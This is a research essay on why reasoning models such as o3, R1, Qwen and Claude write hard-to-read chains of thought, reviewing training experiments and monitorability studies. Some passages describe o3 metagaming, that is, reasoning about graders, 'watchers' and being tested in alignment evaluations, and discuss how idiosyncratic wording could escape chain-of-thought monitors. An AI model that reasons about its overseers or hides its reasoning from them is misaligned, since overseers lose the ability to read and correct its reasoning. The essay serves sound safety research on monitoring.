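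The earlier stages of this project show that knowing a language does not make a model likely to reason in it. Cheng and colleagues first continued pretraining on 784 million tokens, much of it Cantonese or about Hong Kong. They then added the ability to follow instructions by copying the difference in weights between Qwen's chat and base models. The smaller model still reasoned in simplified Chinese, like the chat model from which the difference was taken. Cantonese reasoning needed further training on Cantonese examples.

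Once the models were sampling Cantonese traces, the new reward took effect quickly, levelling off after about 50 steps on simple arithmetic. By then, the larger model reasoned in Cantonese in 87.1% of its attempts at mathematics problems even when the prompt asked for standard written Chinese.

That model also did much better in English. Before the second stage of reinforcement learning, Cheng and colleagues gave it the same mathematics problems in both languages and scored only the answers. It solved 63.1% in English and 38.4% in Cantonese. Poor machine translation may account for some of the difference. If the rest comes from the language of the reasoning, an ordinary outcome reward would favour drifting into English on Cantonese mathematics questions, even without a length penalty.

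Something like this may have happened in coding. After the second stage, the smaller model's language multiplier was close to 1 on every kind of task except code generation, where it reached only 0.76. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of reasoning about competitive programming in Cantonese. The large amount of text in Latin script in programs might also have lowered the figure.

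The two models' benchmark scores are weaker evidence of how much the language rule hurts performance than they seem. On a set of Hong Kong and general knowledge tests, the larger model averaged 74.36 before any training on Cantonese reasoning and 73.16 at the end. The smaller one fell from 69.51 to 62.80. These changes combine the effects of several training stages. Fine-tuning alone lowered the larger model's score by 12 points by damaging its reasoning, and reinforcement learning then recovered most of the loss. The reinforcement learning stage trained the model on multiple-choice science questions and on following instructions, either of which would probably have raised the scores whatever language the model used.

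The results show that a 30-billion-parameter model can keep to a language with little written text and finish close to its starting score. Cheng and colleagues trained each model size once, always with the multiplier, so they would need a second run with the same data and $m$ fixed at 1 to measure how much the rule itself lowers the score.

### Whether this is ordinary bilingual writing

People fluent in two languages switch between them out of habit or because a word in the other language is handier. So a model that mixes languages may just be imitating how bilingual people write.

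The best evidence for this is a typing mistake in a Chinese phrase from a reasoning trace. 1a3orn, whose post on DeepSeek V3.2 argues that its English shorthand comes from human notes, argues the same about the Chinese words in traces and gives an example containing 也不知到. The phrase is meaningless as written, but it is one character away from 也不知道 ("also don't know"), and the two final characters sound alike. A person typing Chinese phonetically can easily select the wrong one. A language model doesn't type, so it very probably learned the error from text that someone had typed in a hurry.

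The mistake would serve no purpose in a private code, and it would not help make text shorter. But 1a3orn reports seeing such errors only a few times, and they show where a phrase came from, not why models write in this style so often. QwQ-32B-Preview mixed languages on 77.4% of the Chinese problems, while its instruction-tuned relative did so on 8.8%. Both had presumably seen much the same human text in pretraining, so something later in training must have made the style more common. Reinforcement learning could have done this by favouring rough, exploratory working that tends to reach the right answer, if mixed vocabulary often occurs in that kind of working.

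If models mix languages by imitating bilingual people, the borrowed words should keep their usual meanings, and a bilingual reader should be able to follow the trace. The published examples mostly fit this prediction, including QwQ's "similar triangles" and the replacements that Apollo found in GPT-5.3-Codex. Translation can handle such text, but it would not help with o3's "illusions", which is already in English.

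## Whether odd wording comes from reinforcement or from the text a model started with

Researchers who have read many reasoning traces disagree about where o3's odd English came from. Bronson Schoen, of the AI evaluation group Apollo Research, thinks that outcome rewards shift the meanings of words by default. He takes readable traces as a sign that a developer put some pressure on the reasoning, deliberately or by accident. The pseudonymous writers 1a3orn and nostalgebraist doubt this. They put more weight on the text a model learned to reason from before reinforcement learning began, and on faults and other details of particular training runs.

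The positions are closer than they sound. Schoen doesn't expect models to invent a new language, and he thinks easy countermeasures would probably work. His opponents don't claim that a model left alone will end up writing the tidy English of a chat assistant. All three regard the long loops of repeated words in o3's traces as a defect. They still disagree about whether an ordinary long run of reinforcement learning, starting from readable text, will change what words mean enough to mislead a reader.

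Schoen compares the likely result to the notes he typed on his phone, in a shorthand that developed over time and that nobody else could read. 1a3orn accepts that models may give words like "watchers" a more specialised sense, but regards this as jargon and says bored children can invent more than that in a few minutes.

### How common o3's odd words are

1a3orn at first suspected that the published examples were perhaps the strangest one in a thousand, but word counts ruled that out. For their 2025 anti-scheming paper, Apollo Research and OpenAI compared how often words appeared in o3's traces and in general web text. "Overshadow" was up to about 60,000 times as common in the traces. The odd words, including "marinade", were more common on GPQA science questions than in tests for scheming (the covert pursuit of a hidden goal). 1a3orn conceded that the words were very common but remained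 wary of how people had chosen which full transcripts to publish.

The ratio is so large partly because "overshadow" is rare in ordinary writing. If it appeared once in every five million words of web text, for example, 60,000 times that rate would be 1.2% of all words, which would still startle a reader.

Loops also inflate these word counts. When nostalgebraist asked o3 to work out the meaning of a string of its own odd words, the model wrote one 14-word phrase 14 times in a row. The phrase contains "overshadow" twice, so a single loop produced 28 uses. A count from the finished model therefore can't show whether o3 often used a word in a private sense or just repeated it in a loop, and the two may have different causes.

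### o3 before and after safety training

OpenAI trained o3 for capability first and for safety afterwards, so versions saved between the two stages show the effects of the first. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) examined such versions in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a study published by OpenAI. Metagaming is reasoning about how a task is graded or overseen when this is not part of the task's scenario. In one test, the model keeps a log in which some values break a limit, and it may start to reason about what kind of grader will read its entries.

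Early in capabilities training, the model rarely used "watchers", "scoreboard" or "aggregator". OpenAI found that all three became more common as training went on, and that a growing share of their uses referred to an overseer or grader outside the story. In the log test, metagaming rose steadily while the reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer traces don't explain that rise.

This is good evidence that the model's vocabulary changed during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. It is weaker evidence that the meanings of words changed, because the model's subject matter was changing too. The share of alignment tests in which it mentioned being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%, and a model that reasons more about graders will use more words for them. In the same analysis, the word "reward" also came to refer more often to something outside the story. But "reward" can mean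 a training score as naturally as a payoff in a game, so what it refers to can change while its meaning stays the same.

"Aggregator" is a better candidate for a new meaning, since few people would call a grader that. A more informative measure would be the share of the model's references to graders that use the word. If that share rises, the odd word is displacing the plain one, but if only the total count rises, the model is just talking about graders more.

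The change could matter to a monitor either way. OpenAI reports that these words took extensive manual review to find, whereas "disclaim" and "illusions" stand out in a comparison of word frequencies. A search for "grader" would miss "scoreboard". However, the study could sort uses of the word by what they referred to, so the context still showed what it meant. The speaker in the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* also notes that models already use words idiosyncratically, and finds it unclear how much this hampers monitoring.

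Schoen also reports that loops like "disclaim disclaim illusions" are much rarer in the transcripts from before safety training, and concludes that safety training produced most of them. At that stage OpenAI fine-tuned o3 directly on reasoning traces as part of deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason through written safety rules. The finding surprised Schoen, who had understood from OpenAI that safety training hardly affected readability, and it is more believable because he wasn't looking for it.

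There is little published evidence for this claim, though. OpenAI's post on metagaming doesn't give loop counts for either stage or attribute the loops to safety training. The few full transcripts OpenAI released show that the earlier model could reason without looping, but not how often it looped. Schoen is probably right about the direction of the change, but its size is unknown.

o3 used the words in the loops before safety training. Every trace quoted in the post comes from late in capabilities training, and the traces already contain "vantage", "parted" and "illusions" in senses not found in any dictionary. One reads "The final reward of this conversation (makes illusions) may test". Safety training may still have taught o3 to repeat these words. The post follows "watchers" through training but not "illusions", which could have been in o3's reasoning before reinforcement learning began.

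The timing of the loops does little to change nostalgebraist's view. He agrees that they probably didn't help the model reason and that reinforcement learning didn't cause them. But he finds even the earlier o3 transcripts much harder to read than any other laboratory's, including those of R1-Zero, whose reasoning DeepSeek left unconstrained. He argues that if outcome rewards produced o3's style by default, R1-Zero should have developed it too. Schoen answers that R1-Zero did drift, and that DeepSeek reported its poor readability and then fine-tuned R1 on readable traces to correct it. Both points seem right to me, though limited, and together they favour a modest version of Schoen's view.

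Training on outcome rewards, with little else to guide the wording, can make reasoning traces somewhat harder to read, but R1-Zero gives no reason to think that it usually produces traces like o3's.

### Comparing DeepSeek, Qwen and Claude

In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, Jose tested ten reasoning models from several developers, and all except the six Claude models sometimes wrote illegible traces. DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary chat model, almost never did. Since R1 and R1-Zero were both built on V3, he takes the difference as a sign that reinforcement learning was responsible.

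The comparison doesn't show the same model before and after reinforcement, because R1-Zero started from V3's pretrained base, while the chat model had also been through fine-tuning and human feedback. Length may also explain some of the difference, since Jose found that illegible text is much more likely late in a trace, and a chat model usually writes much less before it answers. R1-Zero's score is also in doubt because of the hosting problem that nostalgebraist found with R1 in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*.

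Qwen3's results suggest that starting from readable text may not be enough to keep a model's reasoning readable. According to Jose's post on the same tests, its developers fine-tuned it on clean traces in two separate stages, yet it too sometimes wrote illegible ones. A hosting problem like R1's could have been the cause.

Claude's readable traces look like the best evidence against drift by default, but Schoen replies that Anthropic has repeatedly applied training to those traces. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* collects the known cases from Anthropic's own disclosures. Anthropic (2025) disclosed the Opus 4 case in its pilot sabotage risk report, which METR, an independent evaluator, reviewed at Anthropic's request. Zvi (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that a later Anthropic report also covers the problem.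 The figure for the newest models in the table comes from the news page of Webull, a trading platform.

| Claude model | How its reasoning reached the training signal |
|---|---|
| Opus 4 | Anthropic had unclear priorities about whether to avoid this |
| Opus 4.6 | One error affected under 0.01% of samples, near the end of training; a second was the error that affected Mythos Preview |
| Sonnet 4.6 | The same error as in Mythos Preview |
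| Mythos Preview | A technical error exposed about 8% of episodes |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Leakage in at least 2.7% of episodes |

Exposing the reasoning to a grader favours plain wording only if the wording affects the score. A program that runs tests on code will ignore the reasoning even if it receives it, while a model acting as grader might mark down a trace it finds confusing. Suppose such a grader deducts 0.05 for odd wording. If it sees the reasoning in 8% of episodes, plain wording earns 0.004 more on average. With an anchor as weak as DeepSeek's, the earlier formula then multiplies the odds in favour of plain wording by $e^4$, or about 55. Exposure in 0.01% of episodes would multiply them by only 1.005. Anthropic's actual graders and penalties may be quite different, and Redwood Research warns that even the smaller error could have had an effect because it came so late in training.

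According to a passage quoted in a comment under Redwood's post, the exposed episodes came from three areas: using a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering tasks. If exposure keeps Claude's wording plain, its traces should be plainest in those areas and odder in others, such as programming. But habits can spread from one kind of task to another, so finding similar wording across areas wouldn't rule out an effect of exposure.

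Redwood Research doesn't think the accidents are the main influence on Claude's reasoning. It suspects that Claude doesn't sharply distinguish its reasoning from its visible output, so training that improves the output also shapes the reasoning. This guess is about how much of its thinking Claude writes down, but the same effect could easily extend to style.

Before some of these disclosures, nostalgebraist had used Claude to test Schoen's view. By his account, Anthropic had supervised Claude's reasoning directly but stopped with Claude 4.5, and the newer models' reasoning was no harder to read. If outcome rewards always made reasoning less readable unless something counteracted them, their reasoning should have become harder to read. But the newer models had trained on earlier models' reasoning traces before reinforcement learning, which he thinks could have kept their reasoning readable.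 The accidents spoil this test for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. The 4.5 models are a better case, but spillover from the visible output may have affected their reasoning too.

OpenAI's models are also an imperfect comparison group. OpenAI has disclosed that it accidentally graded the reasoning of several models, including GPT-5.4 Instant and GPT-5.4 mini but not GPT-5.5. It found no clear loss of monitorability. For open models, *Open Weight Training Practices and Implications for CoT* describes a pipeline in which fine-tuning on long reasoning traces comes before RLVR, with little detail about the traces. If a model from such a pipeline has readable reasoning, the cause could be those traces, later pressure on its reasoning, or both.

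### How a new model inherits old habits

Developers often train a new model on reasoning traces from an older one before reinforcement learning. Some of this happens in midtraining, a stage between pretraining and the final training, and 1a3orn thinks it largely sets the style of a model's reasoning.

Fine-tuning trains a model to match the frequencies in its data. If an older model's reasoning traces use "vantage" in 1% of the places where "view" would fit, a new model trained on them scores best by doing the same. The new model can pick up the word this way even if no outcome reward favours it. Keeping only traces with correct answers won't remove the word if it has no effect on correctness.

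In practice a developer mixes these traces with other text. Let $f_n$ be the frequency of an odd word in generation $n$, and let $\alpha$ be the share of the relevant training text that comes from that generation's traces, with the rest free of the word. Suppose that reinforcement learning then multiplies the frequency by $m$. While the word is still fairly rare,

$$f_{n+1}\approx\alpha\,m\,f_n$$

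With $\alpha$ at 0.8 and no push from reinforcement learning ($m=1$), the word falls to about half its original frequency after three generations. If $m$ is 1.3, the word slowly becomes more common. So inheritance can preserve a habit, and reinforcement too weak to notice in any one run can keep it from dying out. The two sides' explanations are compatible here, and the main open question is how large $m$ usually is.

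1a3orn guesses that OpenAI trained the GPT-5 models largely on o3's traces, or at least used them in midtraining. The shared vocabulary fits this guess, since METR's excerpts from GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max include "marinade" and "illusions", and chance should have produced different words in separate runs. "Redwood" follows a similar pattern. METR noticed that GPT-5 sometimes wrongly attributed a test to Redwood Research. OpenAI reports that in five of its alignment tests, the model under study used "Redwood" for almost anything to do with safety or evaluation, and wrote it more often than "OpenAI". The rate in those tests reached about 0.35 uses per thousand tokens.

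The models may instead have started from the same pretrained model or trained on similar tasks. "Redwood" could come straight from web text, since discussions of this kind of test mention Redwood Research. Whichever explanation is right, 1a3orn has a good reason not to count o3 and its successors as independent examples of drift.

If nearly all of o3's old traces contained some odd wording, a strict readability filter would have left little to train on, and a loose one would have let some of that wording through. 1a3orn suspects that OpenAI filtered lightly.

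Models distilled from R1 are a more direct test of whether models inherit odd wording, because they learned to reason by imitating R1's outputs. In Jose's tests, two of them averaged about 3.3 for illegibility, between QwQ and the more readable models. These scores would be good evidence that models can pick up odd wording without reinforcement learning, but the hosting problem may have affected them too.

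Inheritance can't fully explain the odd wording in OpenAI's models. GPT-5.3-Codex had a much higher rate of foreign script than the GPT-5.2 version that Apollo tested. Copying traces like that version's would not have caused the increase, so something else did. Some model must also have been the first to write "marinade" in this way, without an earlier model to copy.

### What each side predicts

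Each side says the other's theory could fit any result. In nostalgebraist's view, Schoen seems to treat every unreadable model as evidence for his theory and to explain every readable one by some hidden countermeasure. Schoen objects that blaming each unreadable model on a fault in its own training is just as flexible, and that nobody used this idea to predict the foreign words in GPT-5.3-Codex. Both complaints are fair, because developers disclose so little that either side can always suppose an undisclosed step in training.

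The two views do differ about experiments in which somebody controls those steps.

| Experiment | If outcome rewards shift wording by default | If the starting text mostly decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Train two copies of a model with the same rewards, one starting from plain traces and one from terse traces | Both develop new usages as training continues | Each stays close to the style it started with |
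| Run long outcome-only training from plain traces, with no grader that sees the reasoning | Ordinary words gradually take on new meanings | The wording stays plain unless the run has a fault |
| Rewrite an odd model's traces in plain English, then train a fresh model on them and resume outcome training | Odd usages return, though perhaps with different words | They mostly stay away |

Quite possibly, the starting text determines how a model first writes, and reinforcement determines how quickly its writing changes from there.

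Neither view accounts well for some facts about o3. Fine-tuning directly on its reasoning seems to have made the reasoning worse, which surprised both Schoen and nostalgebraist. If Schoen is right, pressure on the reasoning should usually make it more readable. The opposing view allows for such an accident but gives no reason to expect it. Neither side explains why o3 came to use "overshadow" and "marinade", or why such words are more common in science questions than in tests of its honesty.

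OpenAI could answer part of this without training anything. It could count how often "overshadow" and "illusions" appear in text written by the version of o3 from which reinforcement learning began, and by each saved version after that. This would show whether the model already used these words before reinforcement learning or started using them during it.

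## Experiments that change one training pressure at a time

Outside researchers can't retrain o3, but they can train small models and vary one setting at a time. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* does this with sampling temperature, token budget and KL coefficient. The team belonged to the autumn 2025 cohort of SPAR, an AI safety research programme. It further trained DeepSeek's 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter distillations of R1, using GRPO on mathematics problems, many of them school word problems from GSM8K.

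### Sampling at a high temperature

Temperature controls how often a model picks an unlikely token. At temperature $T$, the software raises each token's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose a model gives its preferred next token a probability of 99.9% and divides the rest equally among 100,000 others. It picks one of the others 0.1% of the time at a temperature of 1, about 7% of the time at 1.3, and about 32% of the time at 1.5. Real models divide the remainder less evenly, but a modest rise in temperature can still add many tokens that don't belong in the sentence.

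In several GSM8K runs at a temperature of 1.5, odd tokens became more common while accuracy rose or held steady. In one trace, the model calculates how long a babysitter must save for an $800 phone. It subtracts her $240 trade-in, divides the remaining $560 by $80 a week and correctly answers seven weeks, but fragments of Korean, Thai and programming terms appear between the steps.

These runs also had an entropy bonus, and the gibberish largely or entirely disappeared when the team removed the bonus or lowered the temperature to 1.3. The bonus added 0.005 times the entropy of the whole response to the reward. At an average of 0.5 nats per token, a 200-token response would get an extra 0.5, half the value of a correct answer, so the reward directly favored unpredictable text. Without the bonus, training could offset the high temperature by raising the probability of the model's preferred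 tokens.

A longer run without the bonus is better evidence for the accident account. The team trained the smaller model at a temperature of 1.5 on about 64,000 problems from Big-Math, a larger and harder collection. The model still wrote some nonsense when sampled at a temperature of 1, so training must have made the odd tokens more probable. One trace contains the line "FFFFFF need to find the total number of walnut trees". "FFFFFF" replaces "I" or "we", but the numbers and the addition are intact. Gibberish in such places can be rewarded along with the rest of the trace without making a wrong answer more likely.

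The team can't explain why this run produced nonsense without the bonus when the GSM8K runs did not. It also can't explain why a comparison model trained at a temperature of 1 was less readable on the problems it got wrong. The comparison with o3 is loose, because the team calls its temperatures somewhat unrealistic and the gibberish affected the visible answers as well as the reasoning.

### Token budgets

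The team hoped that a tight token budget would make the larger model reason in a compressed shorthand that still worked. Like L1's reward, theirs penalized the model for using more or fewer tokens than the stated budget. In a first run with budgets of 10 and 500 tokens, the model used about 270 tokens on the 10-token problems after 8,000 examples. It answered 86.5% of them correctly, compared with 88.8% of the 500-token problems. With the 500-token budget, it sometimes made up a second problem to use the remaining tokens.

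Longer training made the model match its token budget but do worse at the mathematics. After about 30,000 examples with a budget of 50 tokens, the model had to work out how many metres A beats B by in a 200-metre race if A takes 18 seconds and finishes 7 seconds ahead. The answer is 56 metres, because B runs 8 metres a second. The model wrote that the speeds "are known", gave the answer as 14 metres, and repeated it until it reached 50 tokens. In another run, the team lowered the budget gradually and didn't penalize small misses. Responses fell to about 180 tokens, and accuracy fell from a peak of 80% to 47%. The reasoning was not always coherent, but people could generally read it.

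Two other studies had similar results with different length rules, though neither measured readability. In *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026), a penalty of 0.005 per token cut the average response of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on GSM8K from 78.4 tokens to 29.4 within 50 steps. Accuracy fell from 53.9% to 35.6%. By the study's formula, the average reward on these problems still rose from 0.147 to 0.209, because the reduction in the length penalty was larger than the loss in accuracy. A shorthand that kept the original accuracy at the new length would have raised the reward to 0.392, but training did not produce one.

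*ExpThink* (2026) compares four settings of a length reward. Under the harshest setting, responses shrank from roughly 7,600 tokens to below 500 in 100 steps, and accuracy on a set of competition problems fell from about 55% to below 35%. A milder setting shortened responses to between 2,000 and 3,000 tokens and kept accuracy at around 55%.

These results are evidence against the idea that directed compression easily makes reasoning unreadable, at least in small models. When a model is penalized for using more tokens, leaving out steps is simpler than inventing a denser way to write them. The tests with the lowest accuracy are weaker evidence about frontier models, because a developer would stop a run whose accuracy fell that far.

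Pressure to write longer reasoning may be more dangerous than pressure to shorten it. In a comment under the SPAR team's post, a user called williawa describes training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer prediction-market questions. Its traces were getting shorter because the task was too hard for it to reason productively. He added a penalty for straying more than 200 tokens from a target of 1,000, and the traces drifted into strange language. A target of 600 with a wider margin produced normal text, while a target near the original average of 1,600 produced complete gibberish. He deleted the logs, so this is only an anecdote. A plausible explanation is that a model that has to write more than it can use needs filler, and a reward based on length and the final answer doesn't require the filler to make sense.

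### Rewarding distance from the reference model

In the KL experiments, the team used coefficients from −0.1 to 0.1. A negative coefficient turns the usual penalty into a reward for moving away from the reference model. Models trained this way often solved the problem in clear English and then added hundreds of junk characters. In one case, these were an exclamation mark and a dollar sign, repeated.

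DeepSeek's estimate of the KL term helps explain this. For a token to which the trained model assigns a probability of nearly 1 and the reference model assigns one in a million, the estimate is about 12.8. With a coefficient of −0.05, that token adds 0.64 to the objective before any averaging over tokens. An odd token is much less likely to make the answer wrong after a calculation than in the middle of it.

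Sampling temperature also mattered. At 0.3, models with a coefficient of −0.05 often remained fully readable after two passes through GSM8K. A token that is a thousandth as likely as the preferred one at a temperature of 1 becomes about a ten-billionth as likely at 0.3. Training can hardly reward tokens that the model almost never writes.

The arm with a negative KL coefficient shows that a model will produce nonsense when the objective rewards it. This arm doesn't test random drift, which needs a coefficient of zero, and the team found no sign of a hidden code. For positive coefficients, the more ordinary case, the team charted accuracy and use of the word "determine" but gave no readability scores. The model had been asked to keep that word out of its reasoning, to test whether it could do so on request. Adding the KL term to the reward as well as the training loss gave slightly higher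 accuracy but left the model less able to avoid the word.

*MT-R1-Zero* (2025), a study of machine translation, also compared training with and without the KL term. Without it, responses first became shorter and then tended to grow. Translation quality improved in both cases. Neither study measured readability, so they can't show whether an ordinary KL term keeps wording plain.

### Whether new tasks cause drift

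Sullivan and Koller proposed that drift comes from learning new ways to reason, rather than from making existing solutions more frequent. To test this, they trained three small base models on GSM8K, an easy set of problems, choosing models weak enough that the problems would be new and difficult for them. They trained each model five times with DAPO, which has no KL term, and five times with supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions.

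To compare readability, Sullivan and Koller cut each trace at every tenth of its length and gave the text before each cut to three small chat models, the largest with about 1 billion parameters. The models had to guess the final answer without seeing the question, so they couldn't solve the problem themselves. A guess counted if it matched the trained model's final answer, even if that answer was wrong. The design comes partly from *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*.

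After answering a question, the base models kept generating further questions until they ran out of tokens. The scoring program read only the last answer, so Sullivan and Koller also checked how often the first one was right, which gave an estimate of how well the models could already answer the questions.

| Model | Before training, first answer | Before training, last answer | After RLVR | After fine-tuning |
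|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 6% | 2% | 23% | 32% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 2% | 1% | 12% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41% | 20% | 79% | 63% |

The first two columns count different cases, so they can be added to show that Qwen could already solve about 61% of the problems before training. Its score from the scoring program rose from 20% to 79%, and about two thirds of that gain came from learning to stop. Llama and Gemma had much more to learn, since they could solve 8% and 3% of the problems before training.

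A more accurate model might write clearer traces, whatever its training method. Sullivan and Koller therefore repeated the comparison at similar accuracy, using earlier saved versions of the fine-tuned Llama and Gemma models and of the RLVR-trained Qwen model. In the next table, a negative number means readers guessed answers less well from the RLVR models' traces than from the fine-tuned models' traces. "Sibling" readers are the other four runs of the same model with the same training method.

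| Model | Chat-model readers, best versions | Chat-model readers, matched accuracy | Sibling readers, best versions | Sibling readers, matched accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | −0.24 | −0.28 | −0.17 | −0.15 |
| Gemma | −0.17 | −0.18 | −0.09 | −0.14 |
| Qwen | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.39 |

As predicted, RLVR produced traces that were harder to follow than those from fine-tuning for Llama and Gemma, but no harder for Qwen, which mostly got better at what it could already do.

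The size of the effect is hard to judge. Each number is the area under a curve of differences in readers' success across the ten cuts, and the paper doesn't give the scale of the horizontal axis. If each cut counted as a tenth, Qwen's 0.56 would mean an average difference of more than 60 percentage points, which is unlikely because the average includes cuts so early that nobody could guess the answer. Each cut probably counts as one unit, which would make Llama's −0.24 an average difference of only about three percentage points, though probably larger at the later cuts.

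These examples are much easier to read than o3's loops. Gemma's RLVR model was asked how many friends Lily and Amy have together if Lily has 50 and Amy has 20 more. It wrote that "Lily's total friends is 50 + 50 = 100", which mislabels the sum, then added 20 to get the correct answer of 120. A Llama trace has "2 − 25 = 23" for two fewer than 25. A person can see what is meant in both cases, although a very small model reading the trace might not. Larger models have the opposite weakness, because they may fill in a missing step without any sign that the trace skipped it.

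The comparison also omits the base models. Sullivan and Koller measured RLVR traces against fine-tuned ones, and fine-tuning on worked solutions is a good way to make a weak model write clearly. The base models may have written traces as clumsy as the RLVR ones. In that case, fine-tuning improved the wording and RLVR didn't change it, which would give the same negative numbers without any drift. Running the partial-trace test on the base models' own answers would show whether this happened.

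The order of the steps also affects the score. A trace that does the decisive calculation in its last line reveals less about the answer when cut off at any earlier point than one that does the calculation sooner and then restates the result, even if both use ordinary English.

The evidence that novelty causes drift is weaker still, because it comes from only three models on one dataset. Qwen differs from the other two in pretraining data and size as well as starting accuracy, and any of these could explain the result. Gemma drifted less than Llama even though the task was newer to Gemma. Sullivan and Koller's explanation is that Gemma succeeded so rarely that training could hardly change it. That is reasonable, but it implies that drift is low on both easy and very hard tasks, and three models are too few to test that pattern.

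Whether a solution counts as new also depends on how many responses are sampled during training. At Llama's 8% success rate, a group of 64 responses would contain about five correct ones on average, so training already had correct solutions to reinforce. The rate surely varied between questions, and the model may never have solved some of them. A better test would start from the same model each time and train it on problems grouped by how often it could already solve them. Xiong and colleagues did something close to this and found much lower monitoring scores after training on hard problems, which supports the hypothesis, though they didn't examine wording. The SPAR results show that reasoning can become unreadable even when the model doesn't need new solutions. Models distilled from R1 could already solve school word problems, but they learned to write gibberish once the temperature and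 the bonus introduced it.

### Whether separate runs drift the same way

The two studies seem to disagree on whether separate runs develop the same odd words, which would suggest a shared cause, or different ones, which would suggest chance. The SPAR team found many of the same odd tokens in separate high-temperature runs with different random seeds, including "Schedulers", "Illuminate" and a Chinese phrase meaning "does not mean". Sullivan and Koller found that Llama and Gemma models trained with RLVR were worse at reading each other's traces than fine-tuned ones were, and concluded that each run drifted in its own direction.

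The results don't fully support the second conclusion. If RLVR traces are harder for every reader to follow, the sibling models will also do worse on them, even if they all share the same odd habits. In all four comparisons for Llama and Gemma, performance on the RLVR traces dropped more for chat-model readers than for siblings. This hints at some shared habits, although the two kinds of reader are not strictly comparable. Having each model guess from its own traces as well as its siblings' would be more informative, because a private style should be easier to follow for the model that developed it.

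The SPAR result is more direct because it concerns particular tokens, but the team doesn't report how many tokens each pair of runs shared. The team suggests checking how probable those tokens were in the starting model. All the runs started from the same weights, and a high temperature makes the same unlikely tokens more probable in each.

Shared causes and luck together could produce both results. Suppose that each run develops a habit of using 50 odd tokens, chosen at random. If they come from a pool of 100,000, two runs will almost never have one in common. If the starting model makes only 1,000 of those tokens likely enough to appear often, two runs will share two or three on average and differ in the rest. A few recurring tokens would therefore show that the starting model narrows the choice, but what each run ends up writing could still depend mostly on luck.

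### Crossing a length penalty with a KL anchor

In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) separate random drift from directed compression more cleanly than either study of reasoning does. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen chat model to turn structured descriptions of events into single English sentences. Most of the sentences could be written in two equally correct ways, one a token shorter, such as "knew the answer was wrong" and "knew that the answer was wrong". The researchers trained three seeds for each combination of four length penalties, from 0 to 0.1 per token, and two KL coefficients, 0 and 0.04, for 24 runs.

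With no penalty and no anchor, random drift took a model's preference for the short form anywhere from 0% to 100% within 500 steps, depending on the seed. Learning from its own samples did not keep a model near its original proportions, although the argument of *RL's Razor* might suggest that it would.

With any length penalty and no anchor, every seed came to use the short form almost every time. With the anchor, the preference for the short form rose more gradually as the penalty increased. The formula for the anchored optimum predicts this. If one form is $\Delta$ tokens shorter than the other, a penalty of $\lambda$ per token gives it a reward advantage of $\lambda\Delta$, which multiplies its odds by $e^{\lambda\Delta/\beta}$. For a saving of one token at $\beta=0.04$, the three penalties multiply the odds by about 1.3, 2.1 and 12. A model that initially used each form half the time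 would end up using the short one 56%, 68% or 92% of the time.

Learning to prefer brevity in one construction doesn't automatically make a model terse everywhere. Models also dropped "that" after "sure" and "so", constructions that were not in the training data. But of four less closely related choices, only the one between "the old house's roof" and "the roof of the old house" shifted, and only without the anchor.

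Both forms in this experiment are good English, and each response is one sentence with no reasoning before it. The experiment therefore shows how the two kinds of drift work, but not whether they make reasoning unreadable. Running the same grid on reasoning traces would test that. The table gives the simplest predictions if only one process is at work and the anchor is strong enough to matter.

| KL anchor | Length penalty | If drift is random | If reward favours compression |
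|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Odd wording, different in each seed | Wording stays close to the start |
| No | Yes | Odd wording, different in each seed | Similar shorthand in every seed |
| Yes | No | Wording stays close to the start | Wording stays close to the start |
| Yes | Yes | Wording stays close to the start | Similar but milder shorthand |

The formula also allows a sharper test, because the change in wording should depend only on the ratio of the penalty to the KL coefficient. A run with a penalty of 0.0001 and a coefficient of 0.001 should end up with the same odds between equally successful wordings as a run with a penalty of 0.001 and a coefficient of 0.01. If the two runs still differ after enough training, something other than the reward and the anchor is shaping the language.

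The reference model would have to stay fixed, since resetting it weakens the anchor to the starting model. Clark and colleagues left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation so that the length penalty kept the same weight in every group, and an experiment on reasoning should do the same. Human readers should see the question and rate traces from both the starting model and the trained ones. Counting tokens per step would distinguish denser writing from missing steps.

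The 24 sentence runs took about 31 hours on a single graphics processor, with responses capped at 64 tokens. Reasoning traces are often dozens of times longer, so the full experiment would need considerably more computing time, but a university group could probably still afford it with a model of the same size.

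## Whether the unreadable passages help the model

If reward favours dense wording, the odd text in a trace should carry content that the model needs, and removing it should lower accuracy. If training merely reinforced an accident, such as "marinade" between two lines of algebra, removing it should have little or no effect. If an odd word replaced an ordinary one through random drift, deleting it could also lower accuracy, because the model may need a noun or verb in that position. Putting the ordinary word back should do no harm, though, because the model doesn't need the odd word itself.

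### Jose's tests

The main attempt to measure this is *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*. In it, Jose gave 14 models questions from GPQA-Diamond, removing the answer choices to make the questions harder. GPT-4o graded the reasoning traces in chunks of about 5,000 characters, giving higher scores to text that was harder to follow. Text that scored 3 was condensed but clear. In a passage that scored 5, R1 wrote "the benz Sibelius would have lost the D from C2", which a chemist could still follow. Jose considers text above 5 difficult to monitor.

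R1's scores averaged 4.30 but varied widely, with a standard deviation of 2.13. According to Jose's abstract, larger models tended to be less legible than smaller ones with the same kind of training, although in his post he reports little relation between size and legibility across all the reasoning models.

To test whether the illegible text helped, Jose cut traces from QwQ at the first chunk that scored 6 or more, then had QwQ answer immediately from the part before the cut. The abstract reports that accuracy fell by 53%, while the post reports 36% more wrong answers. If both are relative changes, and ignoring partly correct answers, QwQ's accuracy fell from about 40% to about 19%.

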